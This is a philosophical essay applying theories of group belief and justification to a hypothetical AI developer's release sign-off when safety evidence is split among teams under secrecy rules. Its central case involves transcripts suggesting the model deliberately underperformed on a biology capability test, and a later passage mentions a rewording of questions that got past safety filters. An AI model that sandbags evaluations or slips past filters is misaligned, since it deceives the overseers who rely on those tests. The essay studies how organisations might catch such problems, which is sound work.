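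This account has an awkward consequence for safety work after the meeting. Suppose the alignment team finds more transcripts in which the model seems to underperform on purpose. The transcripts undermine a claim that the team's head now owes the other heads support for, so the head would have to raise the matter as a personal doubt or get the others to agree to drop the commitment. Andersen (2017), writing about science, describes members of a jointly committed group as obligated not to question the shared belief. Gilbert has used this to explain why outsiders, whom the commitment does not bind, can sometimes bring about scientific change. Andersen disputes that explanation, drawing on a sociologist's history of a famous mathematical proof.

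Whoever is right about science, a developer can reduce the problem in advance. Gilbert's rule that members may not leave a joint commitment unilaterally has an exception for prior understandings. Pellworth could adopt, for example, an understanding that any head may suspend the committee's approval on new evidence. An outside evaluator doesn't need such permission to object, because it never joined the commitment.

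### Operative members

Gilbert's basic case is a conversation among equals, but a company with hundreds of employees does not ask each of them before deciding on a release. Gilbert allows for this with what she calls authorising commitments, in which members commit themselves in advance to whatever view their leader expresses. They may then be committed to a claim they have never heard of.

Raimo Tuomela bases his account of group belief on members' roles. He distinguishes operative members, who settle the group's view, from the rest. A group has a view when its operative members jointly accept it while acting in their proper positions and tasks. Their acceptance commits everyone in the group to accept the view and keep accepting it. The non-operative members tacitly accept it, or at least ought to. Tuomela grants that a group can also have a belief in the merely factual sense that it is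 common among the members, but such a belief doesn't bind anyone.

At Pellworth the operative members are the four heads and the chief executive. The directors on the board's safety committee may also count, since they can block a release. If all of them acted within their roles, Pellworth accepts that the model is safe enough, despite the doubts of the three heads. An engineer who is not an operative member may have doubts too, but these don't change what Pellworth accepts. The engineer ought to work on the basis that the release is going ahead, but may argue against it through whatever channels the company provides.

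This is the best description of an ordinary corporate decision, and it makes much depend on the company's own rules. If Pellworth's rules require each head to state approval aloud, then four silent heads have not performed their task, the committee has accepted nothing, and the chief executive has signed without the required approval. The rules may also leave it unclear who is operative. For example, if Anthropic's two signatories disagreed about a Risk Report, it would be unclear whether the company had accepted anything.

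### Whether groups believe or only accept

Gilbert calls the result of a joint commitment a belief. Her critics, known as rejectionists, agree that what she describes is real but insist that it is only acceptance. K. Brad Wray wrote that it is "a species of acceptance", and Cohen had already argued that an organisation has no feelings and so cannot be disposed to feel that anything is true. An organisation can, however, state the premises it has decided to use.

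Raul Hakli bases his version of the argument on whether views are voluntary. People form beliefs automatically, and nobody chooses to believe, for example, that there is a page in front of them. Groups have to agree on their views, so those views are voluntary and therefore acceptances. Hakli holds that a group accepts a claim only if its members, or perhaps just the operative ones, agree to take it as the group's view.

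Gilbert and Pilchman reply with the example of six strangers in a railway compartment. One remarks that it's far too stuffy, and the others murmur that it is. Sharing this view is what first makes them a group. But an acceptance must come from the will of whoever holds it, and before the murmur there was no group to have a will. They say something similar about a department meeting that has dragged on for hours. A professor says that it has gone on long enough, and the members murmur assent. The department already existed, but it didn't resolve to adopt a view. If these examples work, not every collective belief is an acceptance.

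The two sides have also argued about whether a group can come to believe something by deciding to. In one of Gilbert's examples, a couple resolve to believe that their future is bright. She argues that the resolution does not produce the belief, because they still have to make a second commitment, to the claim itself. Hakli answers that this second step requires nothing special. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that the couple might be interrupted or lose interest before they take it. They then suggest that both sides are asking a poor question, because philosophers developed these concepts of belief and acceptance by thinking about individuals, and a group's view may not be quite either.

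A formal sign-off avoids much of this difficulty. Pellworth's committee existed before the meeting, and its rules define what counts as its decision, so its approval is an act of the group's will in a way that a murmur on a train is not. Gilbert's *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002) concedes that something deserves the name "collective acceptance" better than collective belief does, and a vote to proceed on a stated premise looks like a good candidate. The rejectionists' word, "acceptance", is therefore the better one for sign-offs, even if they are wrong about groups in general.

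Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022), in *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, are unconvinced by Hakli's argument. They argue that individuals also form beliefs by careful deliberation, for example when they draw an inference or assess a witness's testimony, so deliberation doesn't show that belief is absent. They also think that acceptance doesn't cover everything groups know. The crew of a ship coming into port can know the ship's speed and heading even though no sailor has considered the whole question and the crew hasn't agreed to treat the answer as its view.

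A ship's crew knows the ship's speed because the sailors' separate tasks fit together to produce a result that is used to steer the ship. Pellworth's teams hold the biology score and the transcripts between them, but nobody may combine the two files, and nothing the company does depends on the combination. Pellworth therefore seems to have the information needed to know that the score is unreliable, but not to know it in the way the crew knows the ship's speed.

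### Choosing a view and knowing it

Hakli tries to explain what groups know in terms of what they accept. A worry is that acceptance is too much a matter of choice to explain knowledge, which has to depend on the facts in some way. A committee can accept a claim simply to meet a launch date.

Jennifer Lackey raises a related objection to Gilbert with two examples, which de Ridder discusses. The directors of a tobacco company all believe that smoking is addictive and harmful, but jointly adopt the official position that it is neither. The managers of an oil company jointly accept that the chemicals they are using on a spill are safe, without caring whether this is true. Both groups seem to meet Gilbert's conditions for group belief. Yet the tobacco company is lying and the oil company is bluffing, so an account on which both sincerely believe what they announce is mistaken.

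De Ridder considers two repairs. The first requires every operative member to believe the claim individually. That deals with both companies, but it goes back to counting individual beliefs, which Gilbert wanted to avoid. De Ridder therefore prefers to require each operative member to believe that the group's procedure for forming its view is reliable, meaning likely to produce true results. The tobacco directors can't believe that about a procedure they used to adopt a position they knew to be false. He accepts that this makes real group belief much rarer than Gilbert's supporters have supposed.

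Under the repair, whether Pellworth believes that the model is safe depends on what sort of doubts the three heads have. If each is vaguely uneasy about this model but thinks that the committee usually gets these things right, Pellworth believes that it is safe. The head of capability might instead doubt the model because nobody is allowed to compare its test scores with the alignment team's transcripts. That is a doubt about the procedure, and if even one operative member has it, Pellworth has accepted the claim without believing it.

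The condition suits restricted evidence rather well, because a head who isn't allowed to read a colleague's file can still have a view about how the company checks it. But it only requires the members to *think* the procedure is reliable, so a complacent committee would meet it. Whether the procedure is reliable, and whether the company has good enough reasons for accepting the claim, are matters of justification. A group that chooses its view can at least be asked for its reasons, so choosing doesn't by itself rule out knowledge. But because the group chooses its view, its acceptance alone is no evidence that the model is safe.

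### Joint views and trust in research teams

Large research teams have the same problem as Pellworth's signatories. Pham (2020), in *Consensus and Collaboration in Contemporary Scientific Practice*, observes that in big or interdisciplinary projects nobody can know everything about the work. The team still publishes one conclusion under all its members' names. There are two main ways to understand what the members are doing when they publish it.

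On the collective model, the team adopts the conclusion as its joint view. Kristina Rolin and others have applied joint commitment to science, and Pham also finds Gilbert's account useful there. Pham distinguishes this kind of collaborative consensus from an aggregative one, which adds up opinions that people formed separately, as a survey does. In her view, both sides in the American public debate over climate change wrongly treated the position of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reports on climate science, as a survey result. Counting how many members agree is the wrong test, because no member can assess a whole report. Pham would look at how well the collaboration works, including whether its leaders are accountable and whether members can take a grievance to someone outside it, as Pellworth's three doubters might have done.

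On the trust-based model, individuals do the accepting, and each relies on what the others report. John Hardwig made the classic case for this, arguing that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence if they have good reason to think that someone else has it. Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, also treats individuals as the knowers, but she wants them to have more than second-hand knowledge. She distinguishes producing knowledge from possessing it. A collaboration may produce a result that no member could have reached alone, but it is still individual people who know it. Otherwise, she argues, it could turn out that nobody learns anything from the most successful research projects.

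The trust-based model describes well how a claim reaches Pellworth's chief executive, who has to take the heads' word for what the closed files contain. It also shows what obligations the heads have to one another.

Uygun Tunç argues in *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise* that an expert is above all a reliable informant, someone who reports competently, honestly and completely. An expert who leaves out a known reason to distrust the evidence has failed in that role, however skilled they are. Tunç gives the example of Diederik Stapel, a distinguished social psychologist who fabricated data for years. His invented results aroused little suspicion because they matched what the leading theories predicted. Journals later retracted 59 of his papers.

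Restricted evidence causes trouble even when everybody is honest. A head may know of a reason for doubt but be forbidden to mention it. A head may also leave a file out of a report because they don't realise it bears on another team's conclusion, as with Pellworth's transcripts. Susann Wagenknecht, who studied a research team in the natural sciences, found that scientists don't trust their colleagues completely. They ask questions, and judge partly by how well a colleague can explain the work. Secrecy rules can stop the explanation after the first answer, which leaves the listener with only the colleague's reputation to judge by.

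The silence in the meeting adds another weakness, because each head could take it to mean that the others' areas are in order. The head of capability assumes that the head of alignment would have spoken up if the transcripts were worrying, and the head of alignment assumes the head of capability would have done the same for worrying scores.

The collective model has the opposite fault, since it allows a joint view with hardly any communication about the evidence. Alexander Bird imagines a physicist who establishes one claim and a mathematician who shows that a second follows from it. They never speak, and an assistant publishes the second claim by prior arrangement. Bird says the team knows the second claim, although neither researcher does. Uygun Tunç objects that nothing in the example would change if both researchers were dead. Lackey argues that a group would be irrational to act on a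 claim that none of its members knows. Both objections would apply to a safety case that a clerk assembles from four signed sub-claims.

A sign-off on restricted evidence needs both trust and joint acceptance. Trust lets the signatories rely on files they cannot read, and a vote cannot replace it. But trust only establishes that individuals rely on one another, and a regulator or customer needs a position that the company will stand by after any of those individuals has left. Joint acceptance by the operative members provides that position. It should come after the heads have told one another what they can, including that there is something they are not allowed to share.

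### What a reviewer would look for

A reviewer who arrived at Pellworth six months later would need different evidence under each account.

| Account | Pellworth's position | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Summative | The committee does not believe that the model is safe. | What each head privately thought at the time, from confidential interviews or messages |
| Joint commitment (Gilbert) | The committee believes it, if everyone understood silence as assent. | Past practice at meetings; whether heads later marked their doubts as personal, or rebuked one another for voicing them |
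| Positional (Tuomela) | The company accepts it, if the operative members acted within their roles. | The written rules on who decides and how, compared with the minutes |
| Acceptance only (Wray, Hakli) | The company accepts it and believes nothing. | An agreement to take the claim as the company's view, and later plans that use it as a premise |
| Belief in the procedure (de Ridder) | The company believes it only if the operative members think the procedure reliable. | What they thought of the committee's methods, apart from what they thought of the model |
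| Trust-based | The chief executive accepts it on the heads' word; the company has no further view of its own. | Who told whom what, and which doubts or restrictions they left out |

The minutes are the easiest of these to obtain but the least informative, because they would read the same if four heads had been confident and three doubtful. Interviews after an accident are not much better, since people who kept quiet may remember their doubts as stronger than they were, and people who were sure may prefer to forget it. Pellworth could easily find out by having each head write down, before the meeting, whether they believe the overall claim and whether they are willing for the company to act on it.

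What an organisation does after a release can help show whether it accepted that the model was safe, but this evidence is easy to misread. If the head of safeguards doubled the number of staff watching for misuse, a reviewer might conclude that nobody really accepted that the protections worked. The organisation could equally have accepted this in the context-dependent way Bratman describes, relying on one premise for the release and a more cautious one for emergencies. A clearer warning sign would be that nobody carried out a plan on which the release decision supposedly rested.

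On most of these accounts, Pellworth can truthfully announce that it has accepted, under its own procedure, that the model is safe enough for this use. It would be unwise to make the stronger statement "We believe that our model is safe" when three of the four heads are in doubt.

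## When acceptance is justified although no one has seen everything

On most accounts of acceptance, Pellworth has accepted that its new model is safe enough to offer to customers. But a company can accept a claim for bad reasons, so a regulator would want to know whether Pellworth was justified. When one person accepts a claim, the regulator can ask what evidence the person had and how well they used it. At Pellworth it isn't obvious whose evidence to ask about, because none of the four heads has read all the files and secrecy rules prevent anyone from combining them.

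Most philosophers who study this problem write about justified group belief. Much of what they say applies to acceptance too, since a sign-off needs good reasons whether or not the company believes the claim.

### Reasons that the members jointly accept

Frederick Schmitt proposed a joint acceptance account of group justification in 1994, which Schwengerer sets out in Jennifer Lackey's wording in *An Anchored Joint Acceptance Account of Group Justification*. On this account, a group justifiedly believes a claim if it has a good reason for the claim and believes it for that reason. The group has a reason if all its members would openly express their willingness to accept it jointly as the group's reason.

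Raul Hakli's 2011 version adds the standards of the group's wider community. A group is justified if it can defend its claim against reasonable challenges, using reasons that are acceptable to the group and that support the claim by those standards. The community also decides which challenges are reasonable. This is awkward for a developer with restricted evidence. If other safety researchers challenge Pellworth's biology score, Pellworth may have a good answer that it isn't allowed to give.

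Both versions can explain how a group may be justified when its members are not. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Lackey describes the kind of case that supporters use. Jurors in a murder trial have all heard reliable hearsay that the defendant fled the scene with blood on his clothes, but the judge has ruled it inadmissible. The jury is justified in believing that he is innocent based on the admissible evidence, but no individual juror is, because each must also take the hearsay into account. *Group Justification in Science* (2010) defends Schmitt's account for research groups, which also make claims based on evidence.

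Pellworth's committee might see itself as a jury and agree to decide only on documents that all four heads may read. The biology score would then count as a reason for the committee, but the transcripts that cast doubt on it would not. On Schmitt's account, the committee could be justified in accepting that the model cannot help an expert.

Lackey objects that the joint acceptance account makes justification too easy to arrange. In her example, everyone at a tobacco company knows the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer and thinks it gives the company a reason to put warnings on its packets. Because of the legal and financial stakes, they refuse to accept it as the company's reason. The evidence they do accept might include a few reliably conducted studies with small samples, in which nobody happened to fall ill. On the joint acceptance account, the company could then be justified in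 believing that smoking is harmless, which Lackey calls absurd. In a second version, the members jointly accept that the scientists are liars, and so give the company a reason to dismiss their results.

More generally, she argues that people can accept or refuse a reason at will. If a group's justification depends only on such choices, it has little connection to whether the claim is true.

The objection also shows why Pellworth is a poor match for the jury. Courts often exclude a kind of evidence because they consider it unreliable. Pellworth restricts its transcripts because they reveal trade secrets, which has no bearing on their accuracy. A secrecy rule can excuse the alignment team for not showing the transcripts to a colleague, but not the company for deciding as if they didn't exist.

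Schwengerer tries to save joint acceptance by arguing that accepting a reason gives a group only provisional justification, limited by the evidence the group *should* have. He compares the tobacco company to Hilary Kornblith's example of a physicist who stops listening whenever colleagues criticise his theory. The physicist's remaining evidence supports the theory, but he isn't justified, because he should have listened. The same limit applies to invented evidence, which a group should not have. Schwengerer looks to a group's members to decide what evidence it should have, and he admits that this brings him close to Lackey's own account.

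### Lackey's two conditions

Lackey doesn't think that counting justified members is enough either. Suppose that 99 prison guards each justifiedly believe that exactly one of three inmates, Alan, Bart or Chris, is planning an escape. A third of them have evidence that it is Alan, a third that it is Bart and a third that it is Chris. So for each inmate, 66 guards justifiedly believe that he isn't the one. If the group believes whatever most of its members justifiedly believe, it believes both that none of the three is planning an escape and that one of them is.

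Her Group Epistemic Agent Account (2016) therefore looks at the members' grounds as well as their conclusions. A group justifiedly believes a claim if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. A significant percentage of the operative members justifiedly believe the claim, and the grounds for their beliefs form a coherent set when added together.
2. If the members fully disclosed the relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, in line with their individual and group epistemic requirements, no further evidence would emerge that left the claim insufficiently probable when added to those grounds.

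The guards fail the first condition because their grounds conflict. The tobacco company fails it too, since its members don't believe that smoking is harmless.

*Lackey on group justified belief and evidence* (2023) questions Lackey's judgement about the guards. Her judgement is certainly odd in practice, because a governor who heard from 99 guards that an escape was coming would search the cells. But a needless search does little harm, whereas accepting on equally muddled grounds that a model is safe could do a great deal. Her verdict is therefore easier to defend for a safety claim than for a warning.

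It is harder to say whether Pellworth meets the first condition. Three of the four heads doubt the overall claim. Lackey lets the significant percentage vary by group, from a single dictatorial member to everyone. If the chair's belief is enough, Pellworth may meet the condition. If the company requires all four heads to approve because each knows something different, one believer out of four looks too few.

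### A disclosure that may never take place

A sign-off that involves restricted evidence can meet Lackey's second condition, even though Pellworth's heads aren't allowed to disclose everything to one another. The condition is hypothetical and requires only that the claim would not have been undermined if everyone had opened their files at a meeting. If the nuclear results are as reassuring as the capability team reports, for example, keeping them secret doesn't undermine the company's justification.

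By contrast, if the heads of capability and alignment could compare files, the alignment team's transcripts would remove most of the support for the claim that the model cannot help an expert. Pellworth therefore fails the condition, even though every head followed the rules and reported honestly.

The imagined discussion has to respect the group's "epistemic normative requirements", which concern how to find out the truth. Secrecy rules that serve other purposes don't count. For example, a contract that restricts a penetration-test report to the security team protects a business interest, so the imagined meeting should include the report. If such rules did count, the heads would keep their files closed in the imagined meeting too, and the condition would test very little.

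A more serious difficulty is that nobody at Pellworth can check whether the company meets the condition, because nobody there can know what the outcome of full disclosure would be. Two developers with identical meeting minutes could differ in whether they were justified, and neither could tell. This doesn't refute Lackey, who set out to say what justification is rather than how to detect it, but it limits how much her condition can help a signatory decide.

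Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, has other objections to the condition. The condition doesn't specify how long the imagined discussion lasts, and some counterevidence might emerge only after years. It is also very demanding. Suppose a group could have found a strong argument against its view, but only through subtle reasoning that it would almost certainly have missed. On the usual reading of such hypotheticals, the condition fails if the group finds the argument in even a few close possibilities. Silva thinks it is implausible to call the group unjustified because of a discovery it could have made only by luck.

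This is little comfort to Pellworth, because its problem takes no subtle reasoning to find. Any competent discussion of the two files would reveal it.

### Silva's detectives

Silva's own account uses the evidence that the members actually have instead of the imagined disclosure. His example is three detectives investigating a possible art theft. Only three people, all called Hank, could have taken the painting. Each detective has separate evidence that the first Hank did it, and none has evidence that weakens a colleague's. They tell one another only that their evidence strongly supports the claim that someone stole the painting, and the team concludes that there was a theft.

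Silva thinks the team is justified, and it is also justified on Lackey's account. Silva lists good reasons the detectives may have for not sharing the details: the evidence takes special expertise to understand, sharing it would take too long, or they can exchange only brief messages. Legal secrecy isn't on his list but would also be a good reason. The team's view is still sensitive to all the evidence, because each detective responds to their own part of it.

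Silva then changes one detail, so that each detective's evidence points to a different person named Hank. The detectives exchange the same messages as before and reach the same conclusion. But each now has evidence that the other two are mistaken, and their combined evidence no longer supports a theft. Each detective, unaware of the conflict, is still justified in the conclusion, but the team is not.

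In a third case, the detectives stop looking after ten minutes. In five more, they would have learned that the curator had moved the painting for an exhibition. All their evidence supports a theft, but the team is unjustified in believing there was one because they should have kept looking.

Silva calls the resulting account evidentialist responsibilism. A group is justified in believing a claim on the basis of some evidence if and only if:

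1. that evidence is a sufficient reason for the claim, and enough of the operative members' total evidence contains nothing that would make it insufficient; and
2. the group believes the claim responsibly, which means that enough operative members have carried out the enquiries their roles require and that the group has properly based its view on the evidence.

When evidence is divided, whether a company is justified can depend on how many members count as "enough." Only one of Pellworth's four heads has read the transcripts. If one head is not enough, the transcripts don't count toward the company's total evidence, and the company may be justified after all. Silva doesn't set a number but says that one operative member, perhaps the leader, is sometimes enough. At Pellworth one head has to be enough, because the company gave each team sole responsibility for its own files. If the threshold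 were higher, the company could ignore almost any evidence by giving it to a single team.

The second condition is less effective at catching Pellworth's mistake. The detectives could easily have looked for five more minutes, but the head of capability is not allowed to read the transcripts, and obeying a lawful restriction is not a breach of duty. The head might still have a duty to ask whether the model was trying.

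An outside evaluator raises a further problem for both accounts, because it isn't an operative member of the company. If a flaw in its private questions makes its biology score worthless, evidence of the flaw isn't part of Pellworth's total evidence. The flaw affects Pellworth's justification only if Pellworth should have found out about it.

### Whether the signatories must believe the claim

Lackey requires a significant percentage of operative members to believe the claim justifiedly. Silva doesn't, and gives two cases against the requirement.

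He adapts the first from an example by John Turri. Every juror knows that the accused had a motive, had threatened the victim, was at the scene and left fingerprints on the weapon. Privately, each juror relies on tea leaves to judge what these facts show. In the jury room, they leave out the tea leaves and reason properly from the facts to a guilty verdict. The jury is justified in its verdict, although no juror's private belief is justified.

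In the second case, the members of a board study complicated evidence and all come to believe a claim. Days later, without the evidence in front of them, each privately loses confidence and suspends judgement, but assumes that the others still believe the claim. They continue to speak and act for the board as if it were true. Silva argues that the board still believes the claim, and is justified in doing so, because its belief rests on the board's earlier response to the evidence. He doesn't claim that the members were right to lose confidence.

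These cases make it plausible that private doubt doesn't always undermine a group's justification. They apply to Pellworth only if its heads' doubts are unrelated to the evidence. The directors doubt their memory of charts they once understood, but Pellworth's head of capability may doubt the score because nobody has compared it with the transcripts.

In *Permissive Divergence*, Graf (2024) argues more generally against tying a group's justification to that of its members. Many philosophers hold that the same evidence can make different beliefs reasonable for people with different standards, such as someone who cares more about discovering truths and someone who cares more about avoiding errors. A group can have standards of its own, so the evidence may require a different attitude from the group than from any of its members. A release committee might reasonably be much more cautious about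 signing off than each head would be about forming a private opinion. In that case, the four heads' justified beliefs that the model is safe would not be enough to justify the sign-off.

Hedden argues in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* that a group's attitudes should depend on the group's evidence and not on its members' attitudes at all. This principle is attractive for sign-off, but applying it requires a way to determine what the group's evidence is when no member has all of it.

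### What the members know between them

Logicians have an exact definition of what a group's information implies when nobody has all of it. They represent a person's information by the set of possible situations that it doesn't rule out. If Rᵢ(w) is the set of situations compatible with member i's information in situation w, then a group of n members has distributed knowledge of a claim p in w if and only if

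p is true in every situation in R₁(w) ∩ R₂(w) ∩ … ∩ Rₙ(w).

The intersection (∩) contains only the situations that appear in every set. Distributed knowledge is therefore whatever is true in every situation compatible with the members' combined information.

In a more favorable version of the Pellworth case, the alignment team can establish that the model did its best on the biology test. The capability team knows only that the score was low. We assume that a model able to help an expert would score highly if it tried.

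| Situation | Could the model help an expert? | Effort on the test | Compatible with the low score? | Compatible with the alignment team's finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Did its best | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Held back | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Did its best | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Held back | Yes | No |

Neither team can tell from its own information whether the model could help an expert. Only situation 3 is compatible with both teams' information, so they have distributed knowledge that the model couldn't. If the alignment team had established that the model held back, situations 2 and 4 would remain, and the two teams together would know nothing about its ability.

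On this definition, adding a member to a group can never reduce what the group knows, because more information can only rule out more situations, as long as the information is never wrong.

The definition also leaves open whether a group can *know* something in the ordinary sense before its members talk. Koscholke (2020) argues in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know* that it can. For example, the founder of a lemonade company protects a secret recipe with a password that has one character for each employee. She tells the first employee the first character. She tells the second that if the first character is such-and-such, the second is such-and-such, and so on. The employees can work out the last character only by combining what they were told.

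Koscholke thinks that the group knows the password even though no employee does. If the last character is a 7, for example, no employee believes that it is, so he concludes that Lackey's first condition is too strict. He gives three reasons for thinking that the group knows the password. First, if someone passed written questions into a closed room, the employees inside would give the same answers as one person who knew the password. Second, it seems appropriate for the group to use the password to open the recipe, and many philosophers think that acting appropriately on a claim requires knowing it. Third, the founder could naturally say that she wanted the whole group to know the password without any smaller group knowing it.

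Lackey would reply that the employees are only *in a position to know*. If an unopened letter on her desk contains a friend's confession to a crime, she doesn't yet know that the friend is guilty, and it would be bizarre for her to report the friend to the police. She says the same of a scientific discovery published in an article that no living scientist has read.

Koscholke answers that people know many things they have never considered. Someone who knows that it is Thursday also knows that it is either Thursday or raining in Peru. But that person can infer the second claim without learning anything new, while the last employee needs to hear from all the others. Koscholke also cites Alexander Bird's remark that in 1945 the Americans, British and Canadians knew how to build an atomic bomb, although the knowledge was secret. The secrecy mainly kept the knowledge from outsiders, so the example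 is weak support for group knowledge that the members themselves can't access. Koscholke concedes that none of his arguments is conclusive.

In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird argues that social knowing requires more than information scattered across a group. The members must depend on one another through a division of labour. Together they must produce a definite claim, filter out false claims reliably enough, and use the result in further action or enquiry. Bird draws on research into distributed cognition, the idea that thinking can be spread over several people and their tools.

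Koscholke's arguments don't apply to Pellworth, and Pellworth doesn't meet Bird's conditions. The lemonade employees can combine what they know whenever they choose, but Pellworth's heads may not. If someone passed a note into their meeting asking whether the low score showed that the model was harmless, the head of capability would answer yes, and the head of alignment wouldn't know there was anything to correct. Pellworth produces and acts on a definite claim, that the model is safe enough, but its process for filtering out false claims misses errors that people can find only by comparing two files.

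### When pooling destroys a conclusion

In the password case, the employees learn more by sharing. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes, 2025) shows that sharing can also make people lose knowledge when some of their evidence is misleading.

In their example, Charles, a lawyer, is on trial for the murder of his wife, Daisy. Alice is the jury foreperson and Bob is the detective. The court has excluded Bob's evidence, so Alice hasn't seen it, and Bob hasn't heard the court testimony. For the purposes of the example, Charles is guilty of a crime if he did the killing or intended it, and in fact he did both.

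| Who has it | Evidence | What it supports | Is that true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | A colleague says that Charles asked about collecting life insurance, days before the death and a week after insuring Daisy. | He intended to kill her. | Yes |
| Alice | A friend says that they were watching television together at the time. | He didn't do it. | No, the friend lied. |
| Bob | A drunk witness identified Charles as the killer. | He did it. | Yes |
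| Bob | Charles handed over years of love letters to Daisy. | He didn't intend to kill her. | No, he had just forged them. |

In Baltag and colleagues' account, people may believe a claim only if they have evidence for it that is consistent with every other piece of evidence they have. If the supporting evidence is also true, the belief counts as fallible knowledge, which new evidence can defeat.

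Alice's evidence of intent is true and doesn't conflict with the alibi, since a man can plan a murder and be at home when it happens. She therefore knows that Charles is guilty. Bob knows it too, because the witness's statement is true and doesn't conflict with the letters.

Then Alice and Bob share their evidence. The alibi contradicts the witness, and the letters contradict the colleague. The alibi and the letters are consistent with each other, and together they suggest that the man is innocent. Neither Alice nor Bob now has evidence of guilt that fits with everything else they have, so they no longer know or even believe that he is guilty, although he is.

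The model has four situations: Charles did it without intending to (1), did it and intended it (2), did neither (3), or intended it but didn't do it (4). Charles is guilty in 1, 2 and 4. Alice's evidence of intent leaves situations 2 and 4, and Bob's witness leaves 1 and 2, so each supports guilt. But the alibi leaves 3 and 4, and the letters leave 1 and 3. Together they leave only 3, where Charles is innocent.

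Other logicians took this loss of knowledge as an objection to the definition. Fernández proposed an alternative that pools only evidence consistent with everything its holder has, so that a group never knows less than its members. Baltag and colleagues reply that people with fallible knowledge can't do this in real life, because they can't tell which of their beliefs are knowledge and share only those. Such people can share all their evidence, and Baltag and colleagues prove that each member would then know exactly what the original definition says the group knew before sharing. That definition still gives a weaker guarantee than Fernández's. If one member knows something and the group would still believe it after pooling, then the group knows it.

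Comparing grounds would not have revealed the problem, because Alice's ground, that Charles intended the killing, fits with Bob's, that Charles did it. The conflict is in evidence that neither relied on. Lackey's coherence requirement would therefore not reveal it, although her disclosure condition and Silva's total evidence would.

The same thing can happen at Pellworth. Suppose that the capability and safeguards teams each have to say whether an expert could get help from the product with a new weapon. The answer is no if either the model lacks the ability or the filters hold. The capability team says no because the model scored poorly. During testing, it also found a way of rewording questions that got past the filters, but this seemed to matter little if the model had nothing dangerous to reveal. The safeguards team says no because the filters withstood its attacks. It also has customer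 conversations in which an earlier, weaker model gave expert-level help, but it saw little risk in that as long as the filters worked.

If the teams pooled their evidence, it would conflict about both the model's ability and the filters. They could no longer rule out that the model can help an expert and that the filters will let it do so. Secrecy makes this harder to discover, because the rewording is hazardous and the conversations are personal data. But each team also has an innocent reason not to mention its bad news, because its good news seems to make the bad news harmless.

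Teams that haven't pooled their evidence can therefore agree even when their evidence conflicts. The three detectives in one case all had evidence against the same Hank, but the detectives who suspected different people also sent one another identical messages. So a chair who hears only that every team's evidence strongly supports the claim can't tell whether the teams' evidence agrees.

### Tests for a sign-off

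These accounts suggest six tests for the claim that Pellworth's model is safe enough, but philosophers don't agree on all of them.

| Test | Pellworth's result | How far philosophers dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| The signatories did not disregard evidence because it was unwelcome or inconvenient. | Passes if nobody kept the transcripts out of the decision on purpose. | Little. Schwengerer accepts it even while defending joint acceptance. |
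| Enough signatories justifiedly believe the claim. | Doubtful, since three of the four heads have doubts. | Heavily. Lackey requires it; Silva, Koscholke and Graf reject it. |
| The signatories' grounds fit together. | Passes on the grounds they gave. | Somewhat. *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence* questions the cases behind it. |
| All the evidence that the signatories have, taken together, supports the claim. | Fails, because the transcripts undermine the biology score. | Little in principle. Lackey and Silva disagree about evidence that would emerge only in discussion, and leave open how many members must have it. |
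| Each signatory made the enquiries that the role requires. | Unclear. The head of capability may have had a duty to ask whether the model was trying. | Little in principle, but nobody says exactly how much enquiry is enough. |
| The organisation can combine its evidence and use the result. | Fails for the score and the transcripts. | Heavily, as a test of knowledge. For Koscholke, a group that can do this may already know; for Lackey, it may only be in a position to know. |

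The fourth test is the most important for a release decision. Pellworth fails it whether or not its heads privately believe the claim. The signatories are also less able to carry out this test than the others, because it concerns all the files together and each signatory is allowed to read only some of them. Until someone has compared the transcripts with the biology score, the committee should treat the claim that the model cannot help an expert as unverified, even if all four heads are willing to sign.

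## Dividing the safety claim among teams

Pellworth divided its safety claim among its four teams in a way that left one team with the biology score and another with the transcripts that undermine it. A team can do careful work on its own part and still rely on something that no team has checked. Whether anyone notices depends largely on how the developer splits the claim and what it writes down about how the parts fit together.

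### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the overall claim at the top and the sub-claims that should establish it underneath. They split these until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or an audit. They connect the levels with arguments for why the sub-claims, if true, make the claim above them true, and why each piece of evidence supports its sub-claim.

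A test result needs an argument connecting it to the sub-claim it supports. Teams can easily leave this argument out because a good result seems to need no explanation. For example, Pellworth's capability team could write that the model cannot help an expert devise a new weapon and attach only the low biology score. That score supports the sub-claim only if the questions resemble the real work of devising a weapon, the testers got the best out of the model, and the model did not deliberately underperform. Once the team has written these assumptions down, a colleague can dispute them. Engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a "defeater". Before a case is finished, someone has to answer each defeater or accept the risk it leaves.

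Pellworth also has to justify how it divided the safety claim. Its four sub-claims cover help with biological and chemical weapons, ways to bypass the safeguards against such help, disobedience by the model, and theft of the weights. Even if all four are true, a customer could still use the model to break into a hospital's computers. Pellworth therefore needs a fifth claim, that the other four cover every serious way the model could cause harm, and none of its teams is responsible for that claim.

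The owner of a sub-claim keeps its evidence up to date, responds to challenges and warns the other owners if the sub-claim comes into doubt. Owning a risk is a different job. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, describes a risk owner who decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. At Pellworth, the team heads own the sub-claims, and the chief executive accepts the residual risk by signing. The researchers also recommend a hazard log, a running list of known dangers, which a company can use to assign someone to work on each one.

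Ownership shouldn't make a sub-claim awkward to criticise. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a company put its own name on a safety case instead of those of individual employees, because the company takes responsibility for the release and people are often uncomfortable criticising a colleague's work. Pellworth can follow this advice and still give each sub-claim an owner by assigning it to a team and that team's current head.

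### What the teams assume about one another

Each of Pellworth's teams takes something for granted that another team is better placed to check.

| Team | Assumption | Who could check it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model did its best on the tests. | Alignment | The model may be more capable than its scores suggest. |
| Safeguards | The list of dangerous topics is complete. | Capability | No filter covers the missing topic, and nobody has tested an attack on it. |
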